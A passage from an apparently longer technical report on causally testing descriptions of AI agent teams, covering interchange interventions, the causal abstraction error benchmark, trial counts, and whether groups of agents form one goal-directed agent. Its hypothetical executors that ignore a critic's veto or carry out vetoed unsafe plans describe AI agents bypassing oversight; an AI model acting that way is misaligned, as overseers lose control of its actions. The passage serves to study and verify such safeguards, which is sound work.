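3. Swap the aligned part between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Connect two inputs if the output matches the description both times, then look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected. These are the "target buckets", and the remaining inputs form another bucket.
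4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and check whether the description also holds for the new inputs that it assigns to a target bucket.

Finding the largest fully connected group is too slow in general, so the method builds its groups step by step, starting from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. The classifier uses either features that a person has labelled or features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

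The clearest result comes from a memory task given to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The model answered over 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues tested the description that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then retrieves the name from that position. They took 512 prompts that the model had answered correctly and swapped all the activations at the last token in one layer.

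Only 24 per cent of pairs matched in both directions. The target bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly fell outside it. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by checking each position separately, so the method recovered a known limit even though nobody had specified position as something to check.

| How the classifier chose new prompts for the target bucket | IIA within the bucket | Pairs that matched in both directions |
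|---|---|---|
| By the position of the statement | 90% | 81% |
| By sparse-autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

These figures are better evidence than the original bucket's score, which was bound to be high because the method selected inputs that matched. They support the conclusion that the description is largely right about questions on the first three statements and the last, and often wrong about the rest, which is much more useful than the overall result. The internal features performed better, which suggests that position is not the whole explanation.

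Li and colleagues also used the method to improve a description. They trained GPT-2-small on a logic task with six symbols. The answer was "true" if both the third symbol differed from the fifth and the first differed from the sixth, or if the second and fourth were the same. The network was right 99.7 per cent of the time. They began with a description that had only one variable, the final answer, and found a place in the network where swapping the variable's value gave an IIA of about 0.78.

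The buckets explained this middling score. The first condition (both pairs of symbols differ) was false in one bucket and true in the other. When it was false, the answer depended only on whether the second and fourth symbols matched, so a place that stored only that comparison could appear to store the final answer. Li and colleagues added the condition to the description as a separate variable, then repeated the procedure and split the condition into its two parts. This gave them the complete formula in the form the network used and ruled out another formula with the same answers. However, they already knew the formula and could use it to describe the buckets. A researcher who didn't know it would have to work out what the inputs in each bucket have in common.

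The third test shows how buckets can mislead. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and prompts such as "People in Paris speak". It applied a variant of DAS to search for a part of the activations that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or other attributes. The IIA on new cases was only 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs matched in both directions. The method produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. A classifier predicted the buckets of new cities with 90 per cent accuracy.

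Li and colleagues conclude that the learned part keeps cities with the same language interchangeable but does not represent language in general. Even the first half of this conclusion may be too strong. When both cities are English-speaking, the description predicts no change, so a swap that has no effect still counts as a match. The same problem produced system B's 82 per cent. Applied to system B, the method would find one perfect bucket of safe plans and another of unsafe plans, although the critic has no influence in either. It would find the same two buckets in system C, because a connection requires a match in both directions.

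The memory task largely avoids this problem because its target bucket includes questions about four positions, and swaps between them are predicted to change the answer. A tester who reports a bucket should therefore also report how many of its swaps were predicted to change the answer.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Testing every ordered pair of 512 inputs takes 261,632 swaps, which is feasible in a small network but not in an agent system where each swap requires several calls to a large model. Someone testing agents would probably have to sample pairs and guess beforehand which features matter, such as plan length or subject. Li and colleagues warn that their descriptions were simple and mostly had a single variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact.

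### Joining descriptions of parts

Builders often simplify a description in stages, for example from network activations to messages and then from messages to verdicts. If every stage is exact, the final description is exact too. Rischel and Weichwald studied what happens when each stage introduces a small error.

Their example is a room with two air conditioners. One simplification removes the second unit's influence on the temperature, and another then removes the influence of the first. They measured the errors with both units at their highest setting, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a common way to compare probability distributions. The first step had an error of 0.22 and the second 0.39, but the two together had an error of 1.52. The chance of a temperature above the lowest value was 39 per cent in the original model and almost zero in the final one. They also proved that, with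 this measure, two steps with arbitrarily small errors can combine into an arbitrarily large error.

With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the combined error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. In the same example, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. The proof relies on two properties of the distance. The distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, and passing both through the same process never increases the distance between them.

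Other distances can lack the second property. Beckers and colleagues show that when an approximation comes before an exact abstraction, the error can grow by a factor that depends on how much the translation stretches small differences. For example, "I can approve this" and "I can't approve this" are almost identical as text but translate into opposite verdicts. A model could therefore predict the critic's messages almost word for word and still predict its decisions poorly.

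Rischel and Weichwald prove a similar limit for components in a chain, where each receives only the previous one's output. If the critic is within distance *a* of its rule and the executor is within distance *b* of its own, the two together are within *a* + *b* of the combined description. The same reasoning works for failure rates. If the critic gives the wrong verdict on at most 5 per cent of each kind of plan, and the executor disobeys at most 4 per cent of each kind of verdict, the final action is wrong at most 9 per cent of the time.

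The limit rises quickly in longer chains. Ten agents that each break their rule 2 per cent of the time have a combined limit of 20 per cent. A planner and critic working through five rounds accumulate errors in the same way. The actual rate may be lower because errors can cancel, as they did in system D, where the critic and the executor both reversed the meaning of the verdict.

These limits depend on each part's worst-case error over its possible inputs, and they can fail if the tester uses average error instead. Suppose an executor obeys clear vetoes but ignores hesitant ones, such as "I have some doubts about this". If 5 per cent of the vetoes in the test are hesitant, its average error on vetoes is 5 per cent. The company then installs a new critic that vetoes every unsafe plan and no safe ones, but words 60 per cent of its vetoes hesitantly. The executor has not changed, but the system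 now carries out 60 per cent of unsafe plans. To allow for this, the tester would have had to measure the executor's error separately for each kind of veto and use the highest figure.

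## Tests on systems whose correct description is known

Testers who score a description of an agent team don't know the correct description. A high score may therefore mean that the description is true, or only that the measure is easy to satisfy. Researchers can find out which measures are reliable by trying them on systems whose correct description is already known.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built such tests from ten simulated systems. They gave each system an accepted high-level description and wrote the alignment between the two by hand. They then deliberately broke each pair by changing the description, the alignment or the system. They were motivated partly by a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor. The tools failed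 to recover the chip's organisation, even though engineers understand such chips completely.

| Running system | Accepted description | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | density too high for the law |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra equations for the two populations | prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
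| Particles drifting along a line | heat equation in one dimension | no diffusion in the equation |
| Vibrating lattice | heat equation in two dimensions | diffusion ten times too fast |
| Simulated magnet | Ising model on a rigid grid | magnetic coupling twice too strong |
| Transformer compiled from a program | the program, which ranks numbers by size | ranks in reverse order |
| Gene network of a fly embryo | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | alignment points to the wrong cells |
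| Two-bit adder, wire by wire | the adder's arithmetic | wrong internal carry, with a second error that corrects the sum |
| Transistor voltages in a half-adder | logic gates | "or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| MOS 6502 processor | simpler simulators of the same chip | one bit stuck at 0 |

### Results by kind of measure

Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty measures on these pairs. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means no error and 1 means the greatest error. A measure passed if it gave a true description a score of 0.10 or lower and a broken one a score of 0.15 or higher.

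Observational measures, such as task accuracy, compare the outputs of the system and the description on ordinary runs. They can detect a half-adder description that gives wrong sums, but not the adder description with the wrong internal carry, because its final sums are right.

Functional measures compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. For the veto system, this would mean changing the plan everywhere, which cannot distinguish systems A, B and C. Several functional measures, including the Sobol index, which divides the variation in the output among the inputs, also gave high errors to true descriptions. Méloux and colleagues warn that they often had too few samples to test the Sobol index fairly.

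Information-based measures examine what a system's internal states contain, for example whether a simple classifier can read the description's variables from them. An executor's activations may contain the critic's verdict even if the executor ignores it. Two of these measures, which score the trade-off between how much a description compresses its input and how much it predicts, assigned high errors to correct descriptions. They are sensitive to details of the data unrelated to causes.

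Measures based on causal abstraction worked on every system and had the highest AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen broken description gets a higher error than a randomly chosen true one. Two other causal measures also use interventions, changing the description's own parameters and measuring how the fit changes, but they gave no score on most systems.

The pass marks of 0.10 and 0.15 were chosen from the same scores they judge, so the pass rates may make the test look somewhat better than it is. The AUROC does not depend on the pass marks.

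### The causal abstraction error

The best results came from a measure that Méloux and colleagues introduced, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE). Using the same symbols as before, with *i* for an intervention on the running system and *u* for the outside conditions, it is

CAE = average over *i* and *u* of *d*( τ(L[*u*, *i*]), H[τ′(*u*), ω(*i*)] ).

This is the error that Beckers and colleagues defined for approximate abstraction, with an average in place of the worst case. The measure also includes a test of the unmapped parts. A tester can estimate it *top-down*, starting from the description:

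1. Choose one or more of the description's variables at random, and a random value for each, such as "veto" for the verdict.
2. Choose a change to the running system that stands for these values, such as one of the replies that the value map labels "veto".
3. Run the system with this change, and work out what the description predicts for the chosen values.
4. Translate the system's result into the description's terms and measure its distance from the prediction.
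5. Repeat with new choices and average the distances.

In the *bottom-up* form, the tester first picks a low-level change to the running system, such as a particular reply, and then uses the value map to find the high-level change it stands for. The rest of the test is the same.

If every possible change has some chance of selection, both forms give zero error for exactly the same descriptions. They can give different scores to a false description because they test different cases. Suppose a critic vetoes one plan in ten. A tester who picks replies at random from the critic's past output will insert a veto in about 10 per cent of trials, while one who first picks "veto" or "pass" with equal probability will insert a veto in half. In the gene network, top-down sampling gave a higher error for a description with the rule reversed because it set the description's states directly instead of relying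 on random selection to produce them.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas had proposed similar measures in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), but those take the worst case, apply only to variables with finitely many values, and do not test the unmapped parts. The paper also gives a reason to look beyond single links in a description. If a system connects the first variable of a chain directly to the last, each link can have zero error while the prediction from one end to the other is wrong.

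Because the CAE is a matter of degree, it can also show where a description stops being true. In the gas, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 at low density, where particles rarely interact. The error rose with density and came close to 1. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the particles' size and attraction, stayed accurate up to higher densities before it also failed.

Small differences in the score are less reliable. Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more accurate in most low-density conditions, but in their figures it did better only at predicting pressure (0.0135 against 0.0231) and worse at predicting volume or temperature. Each figure comes from ten samples, so chance could explain these differences.

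### Six false descriptions that fit ordinary runs

Many of the broken descriptions in the ten systems give visibly wrong outputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore built six small cases in which the false description agrees with ordinary runs. They computed each measure 100 times on the true version of a case and 100 times on the false one, then checked whether the two sets of scores differed significantly. No observational, functional or information-based measure succeeded in all six. The causal abstraction measures gave these results:

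| Case | What the false description gets wrong | Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | CAE without unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | omits a food supply that affects the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| 2 | omits a hidden route to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| 3 | wrong value in the middle, corrected later | missed | caught | caught |
| 4 | claims an influence that does not exist | caught | caught | caught |
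| 5 | wrong rule for a value that never normally occurs | caught | caught | caught |
| 6 | denies an influence that exists | missed | caught | caught |

Case 4 has the same structure as system B, whose executor ignores the critic. An input *x* separately determines *m* = 2*x* + 1 and *y* = 3*x* + 2. In the false description, *m* determines *y* by the rule *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5. This rule gives the correct *y* on every ordinary run. If *x* is 1, for example, *m* is 3 and both rules give *y* = 5. A tester then takes *m* = 7 from a run where *x* is 3 and inserts it into the run where *x* is 1. The false rule gives *y* = 11, but the system's *y* stays at 5.

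Case 3 shows a weakness of IIA, which compares only final outputs. The system doubles its input to get *m* and then adds 3. In the false description, *m* is three times the input, and the output is two-thirds of *m* plus 3. Suppose the source input is 3. The tester copies the system's value of *m*, 6, into another run, and the output is 9. In the description, the matching value is 9, and two-thirds of 9 plus 3 is also 9. The two errors cancel in every swap, as two errors did in system D, where the critic and the executor both reversed the meaning of the verdict. The CAE detects the errors because its value map fixes in advance what each number means. If *m* is 6 in both, the system outputs 9 and the description outputs 7.

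IIA missed cases 1 and 2 because it swaps only the parts that the description mentions. The other two results are harder to explain. Case 6 reverses case 4. The system computes *y* from *m*, but in the description *y* depends on *x* alone. The swap from case 4 would change the system's output to 11, while the description predicts 5, so IIA should have detected the mismatch. Perhaps it didn't because the program swapped only variables that affect the output according to the description, which would exclude *m*.

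In case 5, IIA did better than its definition would suggest. The middle variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but ordinary runs produce only 0 and 2. The true rule switches the output on when the value is 2 or more, and the false rule when it is 1 or more, so they disagree only at 1. Swaps between ordinary runs would never insert a 1. Méloux and colleagues explain neither result, and both may depend on how they implemented IIA, whereas the failure in case 3 follows from the method itself.

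Top-down sampling draws from every value the description allows, so it covers values like the 1 in case 5. This is useful to a team that plans to replace its critic.

### Disturbing what the description leaves out

Cases 1 and 2 need a test of the unmapped parts. Méloux and colleagues replaced those parts' values with random ones and made no matching change in the description. Any resulting change in the output counts as error.

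In case 1, a food supply multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γ*r*, where *r* is the amount of food and γ is the strength of its effect. The description includes only the starting numbers of predators and prey. When γ is 0, the food supply has no effect and the description is true. Otherwise, changing the food supply changes the final number of prey, although the description predicts no change.

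Case 2 hides the influence more thoroughly. The description says that an input sets *m*, and *m* sets the output *y*. In the false version, the system actually computes

*y* = *m* or (*a* exclusive-or *b*).

The "exclusive or" is 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. Both are 0 in ordinary runs, so *y* always equals *m*, even after a tester swaps *m*. If *m* is 1, the output is 1 whatever happens to *a* and *b*. The informative trials are those where *m* is 0:

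| *a* | *b* | Output that the description predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all three values are random and independent, *m* is 0 in half of the trials and *a* differs from *b* in half of those, so a quarter of the trials reveal the hidden route. Changing *a* and *b* together from 0 to 1 would not reveal it.

An agent system could contain the same fault. Suppose the connecting code keeps two copies of an approval flag, one in the shared notes and one in a cache, and starts the executor by default if the copies disagree. In ordinary runs the copies always agree, and the critic's veto stops the executor. But if a veto updates only one copy, the executor carries out the vetoed plan. A tester who replaced both copies with their values from another ordinary run would not find this fault, because the copies agree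 in that run too. The tester has to change them independently, which creates combinations that don't occur in ordinary runs.

Unusual values can also make a correct description look wrong. In case 5, random changes to the unmapped parts sometimes raised the error of the true description, which made it harder to distinguish from the false one. Random text in the shared notes might also change the action of an executor that normally doesn't use them. That would refute a designer's claim that the notes can never affect the action, but not a claim that they have no effect in normal use.

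Most of the ten systems have no unmapped parts for this test to disturb, so the evidence for it is narrower than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues name the gene network and the logic circuit as exceptions, but elsewhere they say that the logic circuit has no unmapped parts. The evidence therefore comes mainly from cases 1 and 2, which they built to contain this kind of error. The reasoning behind the test is still sound, since a tester cannot find an influence without changing its source.

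### How many trials a test needs

For most systems and cases, about 30 interventions per score were enough to separate true descriptions from false ones almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements varied more. For the gene network with random noise in its outputs, top-down sampling needed 25 to 30 interventions, and bottom-up sampling needed more.

These figures come from comparing sets of 100 scores for a true description with sets of 100 for a false one. Someone auditing an agent team has one description, usually one score, and no true description for comparison. Thirty trials are therefore a reasonable start for finding large errors, but not enough for a general guarantee.

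Rare errors take many more trials to detect. Méloux and colleagues measured this with transformers compiled to rank the numbers in a list. Their false description contained one error. If the first number was the smallest, it was given the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a random list of *k* different numbers, the chance of this is 1/*k*. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, they needed roughly 2.5*k* trials to detect the error 95 per cent of the time. Longer lists also needed larger transformers, but the increase in trials was due to the rarity of the error.

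In general, an error that appears in a share *p* of trials takes a number of trials proportional to 1/*p* to find. The exact figure is simple arithmetic. The chance of missing the error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be at most 0.05:

| Share of trials with the error | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
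| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tester needs about 300 random trials to detect an error that appears in 1 per cent of them. This share, *p*, depends on how the tester chooses the trials. Suppose an executor disobeys 2 per cent of vetoes. If 10 per cent of the inserted verdicts are vetoes, the error appears in 0.2 per cent of trials, and the tester needs about 1,500. If half are vetoes, it appears in 1 per cent, and 300 are enough.

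Testers can reduce the number of trials further by choosing ones on which rival descriptions disagree. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of candidate descriptions that all fit the observed data. They repeatedly make a change for which the candidates predict different results, and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly. They stop when no permitted change can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true description was on the list, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all permitted changes.

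For systems A, B and C, this takes at most two swaps, the false "pass" and the false veto described earlier. If the tester chose pairs at random and 90 per cent of plans were safe, the tester would need 32 swaps for a 95 per cent chance of at least one false "pass" on an unsafe plan.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested their method on networks that read pictures of three digits, in which ink colour was a clue to the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of this kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' output differed from the answer based on the digit's shape in 26 per cent of cases. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to determine which description fitted.

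The method can fail when its list of candidates omits the true description. This happened with some networks that bypassed an internal unit every candidate relied on. The method could then certify a false description without any sign of trouble. Twenty random checks exposed 69 per cent of these invalid certificates. A designer who considers only systems A, B and C faces the same risk if the executor gets its instructions from the shared notes. Some of the budget should therefore go to random trials, including random changes to the unmapped parts.

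Finding one failure is also easier than showing that failures are rare. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple formula for estimating a score such as IIA. To be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 trials, and a margin of 2 points takes more than 4,600. The tester must fix the number in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate the fit.

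Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks them, and that narrow faster when the results vary little. In tests on simplified versions of a digit-reading network, certifying a match of at least 90 per cent with these intervals took between 64 and 4,725 runs when it succeeded. The estimated match was 99 per cent in the quickest case and 91.7 per cent in the slowest, so a description that barely meets the standard takes far longer to certify. The cruder method needed 1,141 runs for the quickest case and did not certify the slowest within 10,000.

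The choice of swaps mattered even more than the statistics. The version that matched 99 per cent of the time when each internal unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped matched only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent, so a certificate for mild changes is not evidence of a match under severe ones. A tester may run more trials where failures are suspected, provided that the average gives those trials correspondingly less weight. In Asiaee's experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good match, where it could double the number of runs needed.

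### From simulations to agent teams

None of the ten systems in the benchmark consists of language-model agents. The closest is the compiled transformer, but its weights come directly from a short program, and the main test used lists of only three numbers. A trained language model isn't built from a program that could serve as the correct answer.

The alignments were also unusually easy. In the gas, the predator–prey model, the magnet and the processor, the description's variables are quantities that the simulator already outputs, such as pressure or the number in a register, so the value map leaves them unchanged. Someone testing an agent team has to judge, for example, whether a page of criticism amounts to a veto. The benchmark offers little evidence on how well the CAE works when some of those judgments are wrong.

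All the high-level models are also deterministic. A single exception does not refute a probabilistic description, so the table above would understate the number of trials needed to test one. Méloux and colleagues' software can handle probabilistic descriptions, but their reported results do not include any.

The CAE scores a description together with an alignment that someone supplies, and a sufficiently contrived alignment can still pass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this as a form of the non-linear representation dilemma. They reduce the risk by requiring the alignment to use separate groups of parts, disturbing the parts it leaves unmapped, and changing several variables at once. They could also rely on alignments that specialists already accept for their ten systems, but the builder of a new agent team has no such alignment.

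## Describing a group of agents as one agent

Every description so far has treated the agents separately, with one variable for the critic's verdict and another for the executor's action. People also describe whole groups as single agents, as in "the team pursues the reward" or "the company wants to enter a new market". Such a sentence describes the group as behaving the way one agent with that goal would, without mentioning any member or message.

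Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use causal abstraction to test whether a group of agents can be described as one agent. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has alone. They consider only behaviour, and count a group as one agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does.

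A goal affects how behaviour changes with circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water, but would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. To test whether a group has a goal, an experimenter therefore has to change the effects of the group's actions and check whether the group adapts.

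### Policies as variables

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from the information it has. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops the *mechanized* causal model, which gives each rule its own variable. The model has two layers. The object variables record what happens in one run, such as an action and its result. The mechanism variables hold the rules that produce those events, including the agents' policies and the workings of their environment.

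Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the best policy is to go right. If an experimenter lowers this probability to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn about the change, its policy changes to going left. The model represents this dependence with an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's policy.

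With several agents, each policy can depend on the others, which creates loops among the mechanism variables. A *solution* is a set of policies in which each is the right response to the rest. Jørgensen and colleagues use the standard example of two people who want to spend an evening together, although one prefers opera and the other football. The usual payoffs give three solutions, which game theorists call Nash equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each independently picks their own favourite with probability 2/3.

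### Changing a policy and changing a message

Swapping one message changes an object variable in a single run, after the agents have their policies. Changing a mechanism variable alters a rule for every run, and the other agents can adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference with repeated trials, in which a mouse that learns from past trials can respond if the cheese moves in every trial but not if it moves in only one.

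The two kinds of change can give different results in the same system. The executor in system A obeys every verdict. Suppose a company regularly retrains it on the outcomes of its past runs. If a tester inserts a false "pass" for an unsafe plan into one run, the executor will carry out the plan. If the company instead installs a critic that passes everything, the executor may start to screen plans itself after some retraining. The description "the executor obeys the critic" was true of the old policies, and "the team avoids unsafe plans" may be true of how the policies adapt.

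This makes goals laborious to test in systems that no longer learn. According to Kenton and colleagues, a trained policy that stays fixed is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it can be. They compare the policy to a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. A tester may therefore have to retrain a team under each new condition instead of only rerunning it.

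### When the merged description is true

Jørgensen and colleagues call a policy variable an agent if, whatever the other rules are, the policy is rational for some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Their main standard of rationality is the *best response*:

policy ∈ arg max over π of E[ U | π, all other rules held fixed ].

This says that no other policy π would give a higher expected utility. A merged description is then a high-level mechanized model in which one such agent replaces several. It is a *mechanized abstraction* if

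τ(outcomes of L under *m*) = outcomes of H under ω(*m*), for every *m* that ω translates.

Here *m* is a change to some of the low-level rules, τ translates events, and ω translates rules. "Outcomes" means a set of probability distributions, one for each solution, because the agents might settle on any solution. As in constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the high-level rules has a low-level counterpart.

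### The actor and the critic

Actor–critic algorithms are a common way to train software by reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues introduced, the actor's action *A* affects the state *S*, which affects the reward *R*. The critic's prediction for that action is *Y*. The critic's objective is to minimise its squared error, (*R* − *Y*)², and the actor's is to maximise *Y*, so neither has the objective of maximising *R*.

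Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 or 0, and the chance of getting it is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The expected reward is then

- for action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- for action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average, so the critic predicts 0.26 and 0.66. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, which is also the one with the higher expected reward. An experimenter can now change the environment and let both adapt:

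| Change to the environment | Expected reward, action 0 | Expected reward, action 1 | Actor's choice after both adapt | Actor's choice if the critic keeps its old predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| the two states exchange their rewards | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |
| the two actions exchange their effects | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows that the actor alone responds only to the critic, not to the environment. But the pair always chooses the action that a single reward-maximising agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for every setting of the probabilities, and also prove that the one-agent model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the pair.

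The result settles a puzzle about incentives. Kenton and colleagues report that the researcher Paul Christiano pointed to a reasonable-looking diagram of the system in which only the critic is an agent. Standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although intuitively it does. Kenton and colleagues drew a corrected diagram with two agents, and beside it a one-agent diagram that they called accurate but less detailed. The proof supplies the argument for the one-agent diagram that they did not give.

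The proof depends on the critic being right about both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. Jørgensen and colleagues build this accuracy into the critic's rule, but best responses alone would not guarantee it. Suppose the actor always takes action 0, and the critic predicts 0.26 for it and 0 for action 1. The critic makes no avoidable error, because the actor never tries action 1, and the actor has no reason to switch. Both are playing a best response, yet the pair gets 0.26 when it could get 0.66. Training methods usually make the actor try other actions now and then, which helps prevent this.

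The description also doesn't cover changes to the critic, which is an unmapped part. If someone replaced it with a critic that overrates action 0, the actor would follow the new critic and the pair would stop maximising reward. The full causal abstraction error would count this as a failure because it also disturbs unmapped parts, but mechanized abstraction wouldn't, because its definition considers only changes to rules that have a high-level counterpart. "The pair maximises reward" therefore describes how an intact pair responds to its environment, and a company that plans to replace one member shouldn't rely on it.

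### Two agents with the same goal

Two agents with the same goal do not always act as one agent, even though the actor and the critic do so with different goals. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each agent receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 and 1. But two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model lacks this second solution, so it is not an abstraction of the two-agent model.

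The answer changes if the agents use what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality*, where each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the one-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. So even if a designer gives every agent in a team the same objective, whether the team acts as one agent depends on how its members expect each other to respond.

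### Can anything be an agent?

A flexible enough utility function can make anything look rational. If the utility is the same for every outcome, then every policy is a best response, and even a rock maximises its utility. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this point and say that such a description makes no false predictions but also no informative ones.

Their remedy is to require a *non-trivial* agent, one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other rules. This excludes the rock, because it never adapts. However, the utility function doesn't have to explain the adaptation. An executor that changed its policy for no good reason would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. The condition can rule agents out, but it does little to support a claim about which goal a group has.

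MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They measure how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at some level of competence, than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese appears on the left or right with equal probability. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any utility that is constant or that the agent's actions cannot affect, because assuming that the agent pursues it gives no better predictions than guessing at random.

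But this score depends only on the agent's current policy, not on how the agent would adapt. A mouse that always turns left gets the full 0.69 for the goal of being on the left, even if nothing could make it turn right. Requiring adaptation would exclude this mouse, so the two conditions complement each other. Neither condition prevents a researcher from choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour. As with flexible maps inside networks, the best protection is to restrict the possible goals in advance and test the chosen goal on changes that weren't used to choose it.

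### Ruling out a collective agent

Someone worried about unintended group goals would like to show that a group is *not* an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. Suppose a high-level model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the group. A high-level variable in it cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. **No lost information.** The value map never merges different low-level values of the information on which the high-level variable directly depends.
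2. **Fixed policies.** Each low-level policy that makes up the variable stays the same, whatever the other rules are.

The conclusion follows mainly from the second condition, because merging members that never adapt their policies cannot produce a group that adapts its own. The first condition is needed because lost detail can look like adaptation. For example, if the single label "veto" covers objections to both cost and data loss, a new critic with a different mix of objections can make an unchanged executor seem to have changed its policy.

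The proposition doesn't cover groups whose members adapt to each other, as the actor does to the critic. These groups are the most likely to develop a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues say a more complete theory is still needed.

### Surrogates that stay correct under intervention

To support a positive claim about a group, a tester must show that the merged model predicts the effects of new changes. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this using simulations of large populations. Such simulations can be slow, so policymakers often use a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the totals. Researchers usually fit surrogates to ordinary runs, which doesn't ensure that they will accurately predict the effects of a new policy.

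Dyer and colleagues fix τ in advance, since policymakers know which totals they care about. They then train the surrogate and the intervention map ω together to minimise the abstraction error, averaged over the interventions of interest. They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their test case was an epidemic on a grid where each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with *k* infected neighbours catches the disease in one step with probability

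1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

A lockdown sets α to 0 for a few steps. The surrogate tracks only how many people are in each state. Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate, either on runs without lockdowns or on a mixture of runs with and without them. The table gives the median scaled squared error over five training repeats:

| Surrogate | Mixed tests, trained on the mixture | Mixed tests, trained without lockdowns | Tests without lockdowns, trained on the mixture | Tests without lockdowns, trained without lockdowns |
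|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 8.15 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.36 |
| Equations plus a neural network | 3.35 | 18.5 | 3.59 | 2.52 |
| Neural network alone | 3.48 | 49.4 | 4.13 | 2.95 |

When trained only on ordinary runs, the neural network alone was accurate on ordinary runs, but its error on the mixed tests was about 14 times that of the same network trained on the mixture. These errors could mislead a policymaker. In the simulation, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. In all five repeats, the network trained without lockdowns failed to rank "no lockdown" as the worst option, and in one repeat it ranked "no lockdown" as the best. None of the surrogates trained on the mixture ranked it best.

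Training on the mixture made predictions of ordinary runs somewhat worse. Dyer and colleagues call the loss minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with neural networks, but the error of the plain equations rose fourfold. The surrogates ran about three times as fast as the simulation.

### Countries as single agents

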